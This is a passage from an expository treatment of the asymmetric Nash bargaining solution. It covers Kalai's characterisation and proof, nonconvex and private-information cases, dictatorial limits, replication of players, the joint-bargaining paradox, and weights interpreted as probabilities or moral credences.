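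The lemma requires the strict form of individual rationality. The rule that always selects the disagreement point satisfies scale invariance, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and even symmetry, but it is not even weakly Pareto optimal. The proof fails in the second step, where z = (0, 0) makes a and b zero, because utility cannot be rescaled by a factor of zero. Roth notes that his theorem still holds under the plain form as long as the solution is not the disagreement point in every problem, but that the lemma does not. A rule that favours one party shows why. It gives party 1 the most it can get and, where several agreements do this, chooses the one that is worst for party 2. With the cap of 60 dollars, this rule selects (60, 0) when (60, 40) is available. It satisfies the other two conditions and plain individual rationality, but it is only weakly Pareto optimal. The proof fails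 for this rule because b is again zero.

### Feasible sets that are not convex

Nash could assume a convex feasible set because the parties can agree to a lottery, but this isn't always possible. Qin and colleagues point out that the parties may quarrel over a lottery once the result is known, and that people don't always value lotteries at their average utility. In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product to customers who buy 20 − p units at a price of p. The first firm produces at no cost and the second at 10 a unit. The first could earn 100 as the only seller and the second 25, so tossing a coin for the market would give them 50 and 12.5 on average. If they share the market and cannot pay each other, the first firm earns only about 40.3 when the second earns 12.5, because the firm with the higher costs has to do some of the producing. Sharing the market in this way is strongly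 Pareto optimal if coin tosses are ruled out, but not even weakly Pareto optimal if they are available.

As the proof above implies, the weighted solution remains individually rational and Pareto optimal without convexity, but it may no longer be unique. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) gives an example in which the parties can have gains of (3, 12), (6, 6) or (9, 4), or anything worse than one of these. The product is 36 at all three points, so all three are solutions under equal weights. Party 1 gets 3 if its weight is slightly below one half and 9 if it is slightly above.

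Qin and colleagues found the exact condition that rules out such ties. They plot the logarithms of the gains and add every point that is worse than a feasible one. A problem is log-convex if the resulting set is convex and its frontier has no straight downward-sloping stretch. For any problem in which the parties can throw utility away and both can gain, the maximiser is unique at every weight if and only if the problem is log-convex. In logarithms the weighted product becomes the sum αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂, so we find the solution by sliding a straight line outwards until it is about to leave the set. If the frontier bulges outwards everywhere, the line leaves at a single point, but if there is a dent, a line of some slope leaves at both edges of the dent at once. In the example with three maximisers, the three points lie on one straight line in the logarithmic plot.

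Taking logarithms bends a straight frontier outwards, so all convex problems are log-convex, as are some problems whose frontiers have a slight inward dent, including the two firms' problem.

One way to handle ties is to add a further criterion. Xu and Yoshihara compare each party's gain with the most it could have had, and choose the maximiser at which the smaller of the two fractions is largest. At (6, 6) the fractions are 6/9 and 6/12, and at each of the other points one of them is only 1/3, so this rule selects (6, 6). Conley and Wilkie proposed instead to solve the problem as if lotteries were available and then scale the gains down until they are feasible. This always gives a single answer, but it can be a poor one. In Xu and Yoshihara's example the available gains are (1, 36), (36, 1), (2, 18) and anything worse. With lotteries the parties would get 18.5 each, and scaling down along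 the diagonal leads to (2, 2). That point is weakly Pareto optimal, although the second party could have had 18, nine times as much, without reducing the first party's gain.

Nakada and Nakamura allow a rule to select several agreements even when there are no ties, because an arbitrator may be unable to reduce the parties' bargaining power to one number. Suppose she is sure only that the first party's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and rejects an agreement only if another has a larger weighted product at every weight in that range. In the 100-dollar example, she would allow any division that gives the first person between 40 and 60 dollars. They call such rules coarse Nash solutions. The class runs from the weighted Nash solutions, which are the most decisive, to a rule that allows every weakly Pareto optimal agreement. Every rule in the class always includes the weighted Nash agreements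 for some fixed weights. However, such a rule may leave the arbitrator with several agreements, and in general it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

### Private information

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's tastes. If that is false, the parties don't know the feasible set, and an efficient agreement can exist that no procedure would reliably lead them to. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for the simplest kind of trade, in which a seller owns one object that a buyer wants. Each knows their own value for the object but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, and both people care only about their average gain in money. Efficiency requires that the object change hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

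Myerson and Satterthwaite considered every possible procedure, from haggling to sealed bids. They could do so because any equilibrium of any procedure has the same results as a scheme in which both people report their values to a mediator and have no reason to lie. They also required individual rationality in expectation, meaning that each person, knowing their own value, expects not to lose by taking part. If the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible, no scheme that meets these conditions is efficient without an outside subsidy.

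Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof that shows the source of the problem. A mediator makes honesty worthwhile by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither person's own report affects their price, so neither gains by lying, and the object always goes to whoever values it more. But each of them gets the entire gain from trade, so the mediator runs a deficit equal to that gain. The mediator could charge entry fees to reduce the deficit, but no fee can exceed what the person with the least to gain expects to get. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 expect nothing, so the fees must be zero. The mediator then needs an average subsidy of 1/6, the average gain from trade. Other efficient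 schemes that make honesty worthwhile don't help, because each gives the parties the same expected gains as this one, apart from a fixed payment.

Without the subsidy, some mutually beneficial trades fail. In the same example, the scheme with the largest total gain lets the object change hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which captures 84 per cent of the possible gains. In a simple game that achieves this outcome, both people name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, though a price of 0.5 would benefit both. Ausubel and colleagues object that, with probability 7/32, the offers reveal a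 gain that the parties have to forgo. Parties who cannot commit to walking away would bargain again, and if they expect to, they have reason to make different first offers.

The result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2, which either may refuse, is then efficient. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above the seller's, a fixed price between the two ranges also works, since both will accept it. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficiency is possible if the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs of delay, and may be possible if their values are correlated. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is linear in money and find that people can trade efficiently if private information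 does not affect their utility too strongly.

The parties may also know what each agreement is worth to both of them, and be unsure only how much the other would mind having none. If everyone knows that agreement is better, an efficient procedure exists, but it may be unable to take the parties' disagreement utilities into account. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, two people must award an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. With full information, the standard solutions would give the more risk-averse person a better chance of the dollar, since the certain 25 cents is worth relatively more to that person. If risk attitudes are private and both people are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, an efficient procedure that treats them alike must give each an even chance, whatever their attitudes,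 because everyone would claim a better alternative if doing so earned a better agreement. More generally, if the frontier is straight or the two disagreement utilities are independent, no efficient procedure can make a party's expected utility depend on its own disagreement utility. The Nash solutions, symmetric or not, require that dependence, so in these cases the parties cannot follow them without some risk of breakdown.

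Private information also changes what bargaining power does. When money can pass between the parties and they know each other's values, the weights affect only the payment. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, represent bargaining power by weights on the parties' expected gains. A mediator maximises the weighted sum, subject to honest reporting and voluntary participation. The asymmetric Nash solution uses its weights as exponents instead, but the two approaches can be compared. If the ranges of values overlap, efficiency requires equal weights, and even those are not enough if one party owns the whole object. A seller with all the power makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With values between 0 and 1, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.7, so buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.7 do not buy. On average, the seller's offers capture 75 per cent of the possible gains,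 compared with 84 per cent under equal weights.

A large enough gap between the ranges removes the problem. If the seller's value is between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is between 2 and 3, even a seller with all the bargaining power asks for 2, which every buyer accepts, because a higher price would lose more from missed sales than it would gain on the remaining ones. Loertscher and Marx prove that with such a gap, bargaining is efficient for all weights and has the same outcomes as the asymmetric Nash solution. If the gap is smaller, with the buyer's value between 1.2 and 2.2, a seller with a value of 1 asks for 1.6 and loses some buyers, even though both sides know they could gain from trade. Economists who use the asymmetric Nash solution to predict real agreements therefore assume that what the parties don't know about each other is small compared with what they stand to gain.

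### People outside the agreement

Both properties concern only the parties whose utilities make up the feasible set. Suppose again that 20 − p customers buy at price p, and that both firms produce at no cost. If competition would drive the price to zero, neither firm earns anything without an agreement. Together they can charge 10, sell 10 units and share a profit of 100 in any proportion. The asymmetric Nash solution divides the 100 according to their bargaining weights, and the result is strongly Pareto optimal and strictly individually rational for the firms. Their customers get a surplus of 50, compared with 200 at a price of zero.

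This agreement would not be Pareto optimal if the customers were also a party to the negotiations. They could pay the firms 120 in return for a price of zero, which would leave the firms with 20 more and the customers with 30 more. The payment would then depend partly on the customers' bargaining weight, and they could refuse any agreement that left them worse off than no agreement would. Similarly, whether a wage agreement between an employer and a union is Pareto optimal can depend on whether workers outside the union are counted as parties.

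## Kalai's characterisation: Nash's axioms without symmetry

For any weight, the asymmetric Nash solution satisfies scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives, Pareto optimality and strict individual rationality. Kalai proved the converse, that any solution with these four properties is an asymmetric Nash solution, so dropping symmetry leaves only the weight to choose.

Osborne and Rubinstein give the modern statement in *Bargaining and markets* (1990) and attribute it to Kalai. A solution f satisfies the four conditions if and only if there is a single α, strictly between 0 and 1, such that f selects the asymmetric Nash solution with that α in every problem.

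Later papers disagree on which axioms Kalai used. In his abstract, Kalai describes the result as a full characterisation of the solutions that satisfy "all of Nash's axioms except for the axiom of symmetry". Vazirani repeats this description, and Anbarci and Sun list weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neither account mentions individual rationality. But Osborne and Rubinstein include strict individual rationality, and Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, reports that Kalai assumed it, as did Harsanyi and Selten before him.

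The theorem is false without individual rationality. One counterexample is the rule that gives party 1 its highest utility in S, even if party 2 ends up below its disagreement utility, and settles ties in party 2's favour. In the barter, Bill would take everything, gaining 22 while Jack lost 6. This rule satisfies Nash's three remaining axioms, because Bill's best point is still his best after a change of units or after other points are removed, and no other point is better for both men. Nash didn't need to assume individual rationality because it follows from his four axioms, but without symmetry it doesn't follow and has to be added as an axiom.

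Osborne and Rubinstein use weak Pareto optimality and Vazirani uses the strong form, but the two versions of the theorem are equivalent when strict individual rationality is assumed. By Roth's lemma, the other three conditions already imply strong Pareto optimality, so the axiom could be left out.

### The proof

Nash's proof encloses the feasible set in a symmetric square, and symmetry determines the solution there. Without symmetry, we need another problem whose solution we know. The simplest is dividing a dollar between two people who value money linearly and get nothing if they disagree. Let f be any solution that satisfies the four conditions.

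1. See how f divides the dollar. The feasible set is the triangle D with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). By Pareto optimality, f selects a point on the sloping side, so it gives the first person some amount α and the second person 1 − α. By strict individual rationality, both amounts are positive. This step defines α.

2. Rescale. Take any other problem (S, d), and let m be the point that maximises the weighted product with exponents α and 1 − α. Both parties have positive gains there, g₁ and g₂. Subtract the disagreement utilities, then multiply party 1's utilities by α/g₁ and party 2's by (1 − α)/g₂. The disagreement point is now (0, 0) and m is (α, 1 − α). By scale invariance, it is enough to show that f selects m in the rescaled problem.

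3. Show that every feasible point now lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. On a convex set, the weighted solution also has the largest weighted sum of utilities, with each party's weight divided by its gain as the multiplier. The gains at m are now α and 1 − α, so both multipliers are 1. No feasible point therefore has a larger x₁ + x₂ than m, where the sum is 1.

4. Discard every point at which either party does worse than at (0, 0), and call what remains S⁺. By strict individual rationality, f's choice from S is in S⁺, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives f makes the same choice from S⁺. No point of S⁺ has a negative coordinate or lies above the line, so S⁺ is a part of the triangle D.

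5. Compare S⁺ with D. From D, f selects (α, 1 − α), and this point is also in S⁺. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, f selects it from S⁺ too, and therefore from the rescaled S. Undoing the rescaling turns it back into m.

With α = 1/2 this is nearly Nash's own argument, except that the rescaling in the second step moves m to the point that f is known to choose instead of to the diagonal.

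The proof also works for more than two parties. When f divides a dollar among n people, their shares are positive and add up to 1, and these shares are the exponents in every other problem. Vazirani reports the theorem in this general form.

### How one division settles every other

The theorem lets us predict the result of a complicated negotiation from the result of a very simple one. Suppose that Bill and Jack would divide a dollar so that Bill gets 70 cents and Jack gets 30. If we measure the same dollar in other units, so that all of it is worth 20 to Bill and 13⅓ to Jack, then by scale invariance Bill gets 14 of his units and Jack gets 4 of his.

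In Nash's example, the two men barter instead of dividing a dollar. Every bargain that leaves neither man worse off lies in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 13⅓). For instance, gains of 12 and 5 use up 12/20 of Bill's maximum and 5/13⅓ of Jack's, which add up to 0.975, below the limit of 1. The point (14, 4), where Bill keeps the ball, is also available in the barter, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives they must agree on it. If they divided the dollar 70 to 30 but settled on (12, 5) in the barter, they would violate one of the two axioms.

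The same reasoning applies to wages. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a firm bargaining with a union that cares about the total earnings of its members, some of whom may work elsewhere. With equal weights, the wage is halfway between what the workers could earn outside the firm and the average output per worker. If the union would get a share α of a dollar, the wage becomes

w = (1 − α) × (outside wage) + α × (average output per worker).

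If the outside wage is $20 an hour and workers produce an average of $30 an hour, a union that would get 40 cents when splitting a dollar with the firm can expect a wage of $24 an hour. The number of workers hired does not depend on α, because the firm and the union agree on the number that makes them the most money in total.

The theorem predicts that a pair of bargainers has the same weight whatever they bargain over. This is a demanding prediction. A union may be good at bargaining over pay and poor at bargaining over pensions, but the theorem allows for this difference only if it changes the feasible set or the disagreement point.

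The dollar gives the weight directly only if both people value money linearly, for the reason Danthine and Navarro's example made clear.

Scale invariance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives are both needed to extend the weights from the division of a dollar to other problems. Osborne and Rubinstein show this with two rules, each of which violates one of these axioms but meets the other conditions. The first maximises the sum of the square roots of the gains. It divides a dollar equally, so if the theorem applied to it, the weights would be equal. But if we count the second person's money in half-dollars, which changes only the unit, the rule selects (1/3, 4/3) and gives that person two thirds of the dollar.

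The second rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. It too divides a dollar equally. But if the second person can take at most 50 cents, the rule gives the first person two thirds of the dollar, even though an equal division is still possible.

### Dictatorial solutions

A dictatorial solution gives one party the most it can get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility. If several agreements do this, we assume the rule chooses the one that is best for the other party. If Bill is the dictator in the barter, he gains 18 and the other party gains 0. If two people divide 100 dollars and the first is the dictator but may not take more than 60, the first gets 60 and the second gets 40.

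This rule is scale invariant, independent of irrelevant alternatives, strongly Pareto optimal and individually rational. It fails only one condition in Osborne and Rubinstein's theorem, strict individual rationality, because Jack gains nothing. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk sensitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity of bargaining solutions*, require only non-strict individual rationality and describe all the solutions that satisfy the four properties, including the dictatorial ones.

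The proof does not work for a dictatorial rule, which gives one person the whole dollar and so makes α either 1 or 0. If α = 1, the second step would multiply party 2's utilities by zero, which is not a change of units. The two dictatorial solutions thus correspond to the weights that the theorem excludes.

The dictatorial solutions are also the limits of the asymmetric Nash solutions. Party 1's gain is always at least α times its largest possible gain, so as α approaches 1, party 1 gets almost everything it could. Party 2 gets the most that is compatible with party 1's gain, because the agreement stays on the Pareto frontier. With a weight of 0.99, Bill would gain 17.82 and Jack 0.18. In practice, it may be impossible to tell very unequal weights from a dictatorship.

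Some economic models use the excluded cases, in which one party has zero weight. In one common approach to wages, a firm announces a wage and the worker can only accept or refuse. Anbarci and Sun point out that this is the dictatorial solution, with a weight of one for the firm and zero for the worker. If the firm offers just enough to make the worker indifferent, the worker has no reason to accept or refuse. Whether this counts as bargaining is a matter of definition, and theorists have treated similar cases differently. Driesen notes that Dubra's asymmetric version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows one party's weight to be zero, so its axioms omit strict individual rationality. Driesen's own generalisation requires positive weights and includes the axiom.

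Dictatorial solutions become hard to avoid if the theory may use only each person's ranking of the possible agreements, and not how strongly they prefer one to another. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for the division of a dollar, using an argument they trace to Shapley. Relabel the amounts so that a₁ for the first person becomes 2a₁/(1 + a₁) and a₂ for the second becomes a₂/(2 − a₂). Both people still prefer more to less, and the relabelled problem contains the same divisions as the original. A solution that depends only on rankings must therefore select the same division in both problems. It must also follow the relabelling, which turns an equal division into one of 2/3 and 1/3. The relabelling leaves a division unchanged only if it gives everything to one person or nothing to either, which rules out every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Scale invariance is a weaker requirement because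 it allows only changes of zero and unit, which preserve the information about attitudes to risk in Nash's utilities.

### Other routes to the same solutions

Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 theorem predates Kalai's and concerns a different kind of problem, one whose description includes the exponents as the probabilities of the parties' types. If each party has only one possible type, both exponents are 1 and the rule is Nash's symmetric product. In Kalai's theorem the exponents are not part of the problem, and we learn them only by observing what the solution selects. Osborne and Rubinstein accordingly credit Harsanyi and Selten with studying the asymmetric solutions, and Kalai and Roth with the precise theorems that follow Nash's pattern.

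Other authors have looked for weaker conditions that lead to the same family. Shiran Rachmilevitch's *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution* (2015) keeps scale invariance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives but weakens strict individual rationality to "moderate collective rationality", which is still stronger than the "weakest collective rationality" that Anbarci and Sun proposed in 2011. The new axiom must rule out the dictatorial solutions and the rule that always selects the disagreement point, because all of these satisfy the other two axioms. Combined with those two axioms, it has the same consequences as strict individual rationality, because every solution that satisfies all three gives both parties a positive gain. The theorem therefore allows the same solutions under a weaker assumption.

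Kalai's axioms characterise the whole family of solutions and do not distinguish a weight of 0.7 from one of 0.2. Anbarci and Sun (2012) characterise each member separately, using only two axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and α-weighted midpoint domination. The second axiom requires that party 1 gain at least α times its largest possible gain, and party 2 at least 1 − α times its own.

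If a lottery chose a dictator, with probability α for party 1 and 1 − α for party 2, each party would expect exactly the amount that the second axiom guarantees. The axiom therefore requires that negotiating be no worse for either party than this lottery. Sobel proposed the version with equal chances in 1981, and Moulin showed in 1983 that this version and the independence of irrelevant alternatives together yield the symmetric Nash solution.

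For Bill and Jack with α = 0.7, the guarantees are 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 for Bill and 0.3 × 8.5 = 2.55 for Jack. These alone leave a range of efficient bargains, from gains of 12.6 and 4.7 to gains of 15.45 and 2.55. The independence of irrelevant alternatives reduces the range to one point. The proof again encloses the barter in the triangle with corners at (20, 0) and (0, 13⅓). In this larger problem, Bill could gain up to 20 and Jack up to 13⅓, so the guarantees are 14 and 4. No point of the triangle gives one man more than this without giving the other less, so the solution must be (14, 4). That bargain is also available in the barter, so by this axiom it is the solution there too. In general, if the gains at the weighted solution are g₁ and g₂, the corners of the triangle are at g₁/α and g₂/(1 − α), and the guarantees are exactly g₁ and g₂.

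Two axioms can replace four because the guarantee, a fraction of each party's maximum, doesn't depend on the units of utility, gives both parties a positive gain, and in a triangle leaves only one possible point, which is efficient. The drawback is that α is now part of an axiom. A fair coin is a natural starting point for two parties with nothing to distinguish them, but a lottery with a 70 per cent chance for Bill needs a justification, which the theorem doesn't provide. Kalai's axioms don't justify an α of 0.7 either, but they don't include the number. They imply that some α exists and that the parties reveal it whenever they divide a dollar.

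All these theorems keep the full independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom, which forces the weight to be the same in every problem. In the barter, Bill's maximum gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5, while in the enclosing triangle they are 20 and 13⅓. The proof carries the solution from the triangle to the barter even though Jack's maximum gain shrinks by over a third and Bill's by only a tenth. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a version of the axiom that would not allow this step, because it applies only if each party's maximum is the same in both problems. The resulting solutions still use weighted products, but each party's utility is first divided by that party's maximum. With one fixed pair of weights, this division would not change the agreement. But the weaker axiom allows the agreement to respond to changes in bargaining power when the options change, which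 Kalai's theorem rules out.

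## Kalai's replication theorem: weights as numbers of players

Kalai's axioms don't explain why one party should have a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3, but the second theorem in the 1977 paper provides a possible reason. Kalai showed that we get the asymmetric solutions by applying Nash's symmetric solution to a larger problem in which identical copies replace each party. On this reading, a party with a weight of 2/3 bargains as if there were two of it and one of its opponent.

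### The replicated problem

Take a two-person problem (S, d). Replace party 1 with m copies and party 2 with n copies, all of whom must consent to an agreement. Each copy has the same utility function and the same disagreement utility as the original. An agreement that would have given the original parties x₁ and x₂ now gives x₁ to every copy of party 1 and x₂ to every copy of party 2. The feasible set of the larger problem therefore consists of the points

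(x₁, …, x₁, x₂, …, x₂),

with x₁ written m times and x₂ written n times, for every (x₁, x₂) in S. The disagreement point repeats d₁ and d₂ in the same way.

The symmetric solution for m + n people maximises the product of all their gains. Since m of the gains equal g₁ and n of them equal g₂, the product is

g₁^m × g₂^n.

Taking the (m + n)th root doesn't change which agreement is best, and it turns the exponents into m/(m + n) and n/(m + n). This is the weighted product with

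α = m/(m + n).

Every copy of party 1 thus gets exactly what party 1 would get in the original problem with that weight.

With two copies of party 1 and one of party 2, α is 2/3. This can arise in Kıbrıs's tariff example because one tariff can affect several countries alike. If two identical exporting countries, each with utility 1 − t, replace the European Union and both must consent to the tariff, the product becomes (1 − t)²t, which is largest at t = 1/3. With a single exporter, the tariff would be 1/2. The tariff was also 1/3 when one exporter faced a risk-averse candidate with utility √t. The results match because squaring (1 − t)√t gives (1 − t)²t, so an observer who saw only the tariff could not tell the two cases apart.

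The extra copy matters because the symmetric solution adds up percentage gains and losses over players. At a tariff of 1/2, a cut of 0.01 raises each exporter's gain by 2 per cent and lowers the candidate's by 2 per cent. The two exporters' combined 4 per cent exceeds the candidate's loss, so the cut goes ahead. At 1/3, the same cut would raise each exporter's gain by 1.5 per cent and lower the candidate's by 3 per cent, so the combined gain would equal the loss.

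In the barter, suppose Bill has a twin who shares his possessions and enjoys them just as much. The brothers' weight is 2/3, so they keep the ball. Each of them gains 14 and Jack gains 4. A third brother would raise the weight to 3/4 without changing the bargain, because (14, 4) is the solution for every weight from 7/11 to 7/9. A fourth would raise the weight to 4/5 and each brother's gain to 14.4.

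Replication produces only weights that are ratios of whole numbers. A weight of 1/√2, about 0.7071, is irrational, but 12 copies of one player against 5 of the other give 0.7059, 29 against 12 give 0.7073, and 70 against 29 give 0.7071. On a convex set the solution changes continuously with the weight, so the agreements in these larger problems approach the one for 1/√2. *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) accordingly describes Kalai's result as covering replications "or limits of such replications". No finite number of copies gives the weights 0 and 1, which belong to the dictatorial solutions.

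Vazirani uses this theorem to justify the term "clout", since a player with a clout of 3 gets what each of three copies would get. The same holds for any number of players. However, the theorem doesn't make solutions easier to calculate, because adding copies turns a two-player problem into a larger one, which lacks the properties that make two-player problems easy.

### Copies who share and copies who divide

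Kalai's copies of a player never compete, because whatever utility one copy gets, they all get. This fits a tariff or a household's choice of where to live, but not a sum of money that the copies must divide among themselves. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) argues that Kalai's definition restricts the copies too much, and proposes letting them divide their side's utility in any way. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, call Kalai's kind of replication non-conflictual and the other kind conflictual.

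Under Nash's solution, each side's total comes out the same in both. Suppose that the copies of party 1 have a gain of g₁ to divide between them. The product of their m shares is largest when the shares are equal, and it is then (g₁/m)^m. The same holds for the other side, so the symmetric solution maximises

(g₁/m)^m × (g₂/n)^n,

which differs from g₁^m × g₂^n only by a constant factor. If two copies of the first person and one of the second divide 100 dollars, and all value money linearly, the two copies together get two thirds.

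Whether each copy gains depends on whether the copies have to divide the money. If both can enjoy the whole 66.67 dollars, as a couple might enjoy a shared garden, each is better off than one person bargaining alone, who would get 50. If they have to divide it, each gets 33.33, so adding the second copy increases the side's total but leaves the first copy worse off.

The connection between numbers and power also depends on using Nash's product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. Copies who share everything have the same maximum as the original, so adding them doesn't change the solution, as Kalai also noticed. But if two copies and the other player must divide 100 dollars, each could gain at most 100, so each gets a third. The two copies then get two thirds between them, as they do under Nash's solution.

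Kalai's observation also exposes a weakness in Nash's solution, under which a person can often get more by pretending to be two, for example by sending two representatives with identical interests and insisting that both must sign. The other side would presumably refuse to count the second representative, or would send a second one of its own. To explain real bargaining power with the theorem, we therefore need to know who counts as a separate bargainer, which the feasible set does not specify.

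### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that bargainers can lose by merging. Three people who value money linearly can divide 100 dollars if all of them agree, and the symmetric solution gives each 33.33. If two of them bargain as one and share the proceeds equally, each of the two remaining bargainers gets 50. The partners then get 25 apiece, and the third person gains 16.67 dollars. The merger changes the three people's weights from 1/3 each to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

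This is a paradox because people usually form unions and cartels to get more. One response is to accept the result as a feature of a special problem, in which each of the three people could already block any agreement, so the partners went from two vetoes to one by joining. *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* treats a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under its solution, coalitions are unprofitable in "pure" bargaining, where nothing can happen without everyone's consent, but some can profit where smaller groups can achieve something by themselves.

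A simple case shows the difference. Suppose that an employer earns 100 with two workers, 80 with either one, and nothing alone. If the workers bargain separately, each assuming the other will be employed, the employer loses only 20 by failing to agree with one of them. Splitting that 20 equally gives each worker 10. If the workers bargain together, the employer loses all 100 by failing to agree, and half of that gives each worker 25. The workers gain by bargaining together because the employer can no longer threaten to hire only one of them, a threat that is absent from Harsanyi's example.

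The paradox does not depend on one rule. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) examined several rules for games in which people belong to coalitions, and proved that in pure bargaining problems all of them give the solution that Chae and Heidhues and, independently, Vidal-Puga had studied. In richer settings, mergers are not always profitable. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, model two groups of workers with different skills who choose between separate unions and a joint one. Under the asymmetric Nash solution, at least one group does better by staying separate, and sometimes both do. But Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that two players in separate markets, such as two local cable operators negotiating with broadcasters, can increase their bargaining power by integrating.

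A second response is to let partners who merge keep their individual chances of making a proposal. Vidal-Puga, in *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, models such a negotiation as a sequence of proposals, and the paradox disappears in the example he examines. On this account, a merger weakens its members if it reduces their share of the proposals.

### What a group should weigh

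The most direct reply is to let the group keep its members' weights. If two partners who bargain through one representative count as two people, their weight is 2/3 and they still receive 66.67 dollars after merging. This applies the replication theorem in reverse.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, show that this is one choice out of many. Every solution that satisfies their axioms for bargaining between groups, which include a consistency condition, gives a group of c people bargaining power proportional to c^k, for some constant k ≥ 0. The table applies several values of k to Harsanyi's example.

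| k | Weight of the two partners together | Their total | Each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 58.6 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80 | 40 |

With k = 0 every group has the same weight, whatever its size, which produces the paradox. With k = 1 a group's weight equals its size. Merging is harmful when k is below 1 and profitable when k is above 1. The axioms do not determine k, so they do not settle whether merging is harmful or profitable.

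Weighting each side by its number of members is plausible when three friends divide a sum of money, but not when large groups bargain. A union with 1,000 members facing a single owner would have a weight of 1000/1001 and take 99.9 per cent of the surplus. If the firm had 9,000 shareholders instead, the union's weight would drop to 1/10, even if production and the negotiations were unchanged.

In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model the negotiations themselves and find that a group's total share does not depend on its size. Two groups bargain over a fixed surplus, and each must ratify the deal by a majority of a given size. A group's share increases with the majority required, so a group that needs the consent of nine members in ten does better than one that needs six in ten. Size affects only how the members divide their share, with larger groups dividing it more unequally. The ratification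 rule in this model thus has the role that the number of players has in the replication theorem.

### Weights as probabilities

In Harsanyi and Selten's solution for bargainers with private information, the exponents are probabilities. Suppose a buyer faces a seller who has low costs with probability 0.6 and high costs with probability 0.4, and everyone knows the buyer's value. The solution maximises

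(buyer's gain)^1 × (low-cost seller's gain)^0.6 × (high-cost seller's gain)^0.4.

The seller's exponents add up to 1, the same as the buyer's, so they only divide the seller's weight among the seller's possible types.

Probabilities are the natural exponents here because the solution then stays the same when a type is split into subtypes with the same gains. If we split the low-cost seller into a left-handed and a right-handed type, each with probability 0.3 and gain g, their combined factor is g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6, as before. If each type had an exponent of 1 instead, the split would double the influence of low costs for no reason. Harsanyi and Selten made it an axiom that such a split must not change the solution.

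Replicating Bill raises the weight because it adds a person to the bargaining, whereas giving the low-cost seller a second label does not. Kalai's theorem therefore supports a claim about the number of people, and the other theorem supports a claim about the probability that a person is of a certain type.

Johannes Treutlein's model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* combines the two ideas. Its players live too far apart in the universe to communicate or affect one another, but they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. If they value different things, all of them may gain by pursuing a compromise. Each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, but has only probabilities for the others' types. Treutlein proposes the compromise that maximises the product of the types' gains, each raised to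 the power of that type's prior probability.

One justification for weighting types by probability is again that splitting a type in two leaves the result unchanged. The other is that the weighting is fair from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how the types are distributed, since a more probable type is expected to occupy more universes. Among a million players, a type with probability 0.3 has an expected 300,000 members, so weighting by probability amounts to Kalai's replication with each type's expected number of members as its number of copies.

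The justification is incomplete, however. Harsanyi and Selten's axioms cover two-player games and do not apply directly to this one, and the model's definition of the Nash solution permits any set of weights. The players here also have no veto, so a subgroup can cooperate by itself, and in some cases all its members would do better that way than under the Nash compromise. Weights based only on how common a type is do not reflect what its members could achieve without the other players.

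### Weights as degrees of belief

The exponents can also represent a person's credences in different moral theories, meaning how likely she thinks each theory is to be true. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider someone who is unsure which theory is true, and they treat the theories as bargainers weighted by these credences.

Suppose James has 70 per cent credence in a theory on which only relieving poverty matters and 30 per cent in one on which only animal welfare matters. On each theory, value is linear in the money given to its cause, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst available outcome. James then gives 70 per cent of his charity budget to poverty and 30 per cent to animals, just as two people with these weights would divide a dollar. The rule can also favour a compromise. If each theory assigns 1 to its preferred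 option, 0 to the other theory's preferred option and 0.7 to a third option, the rule picks the third option at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

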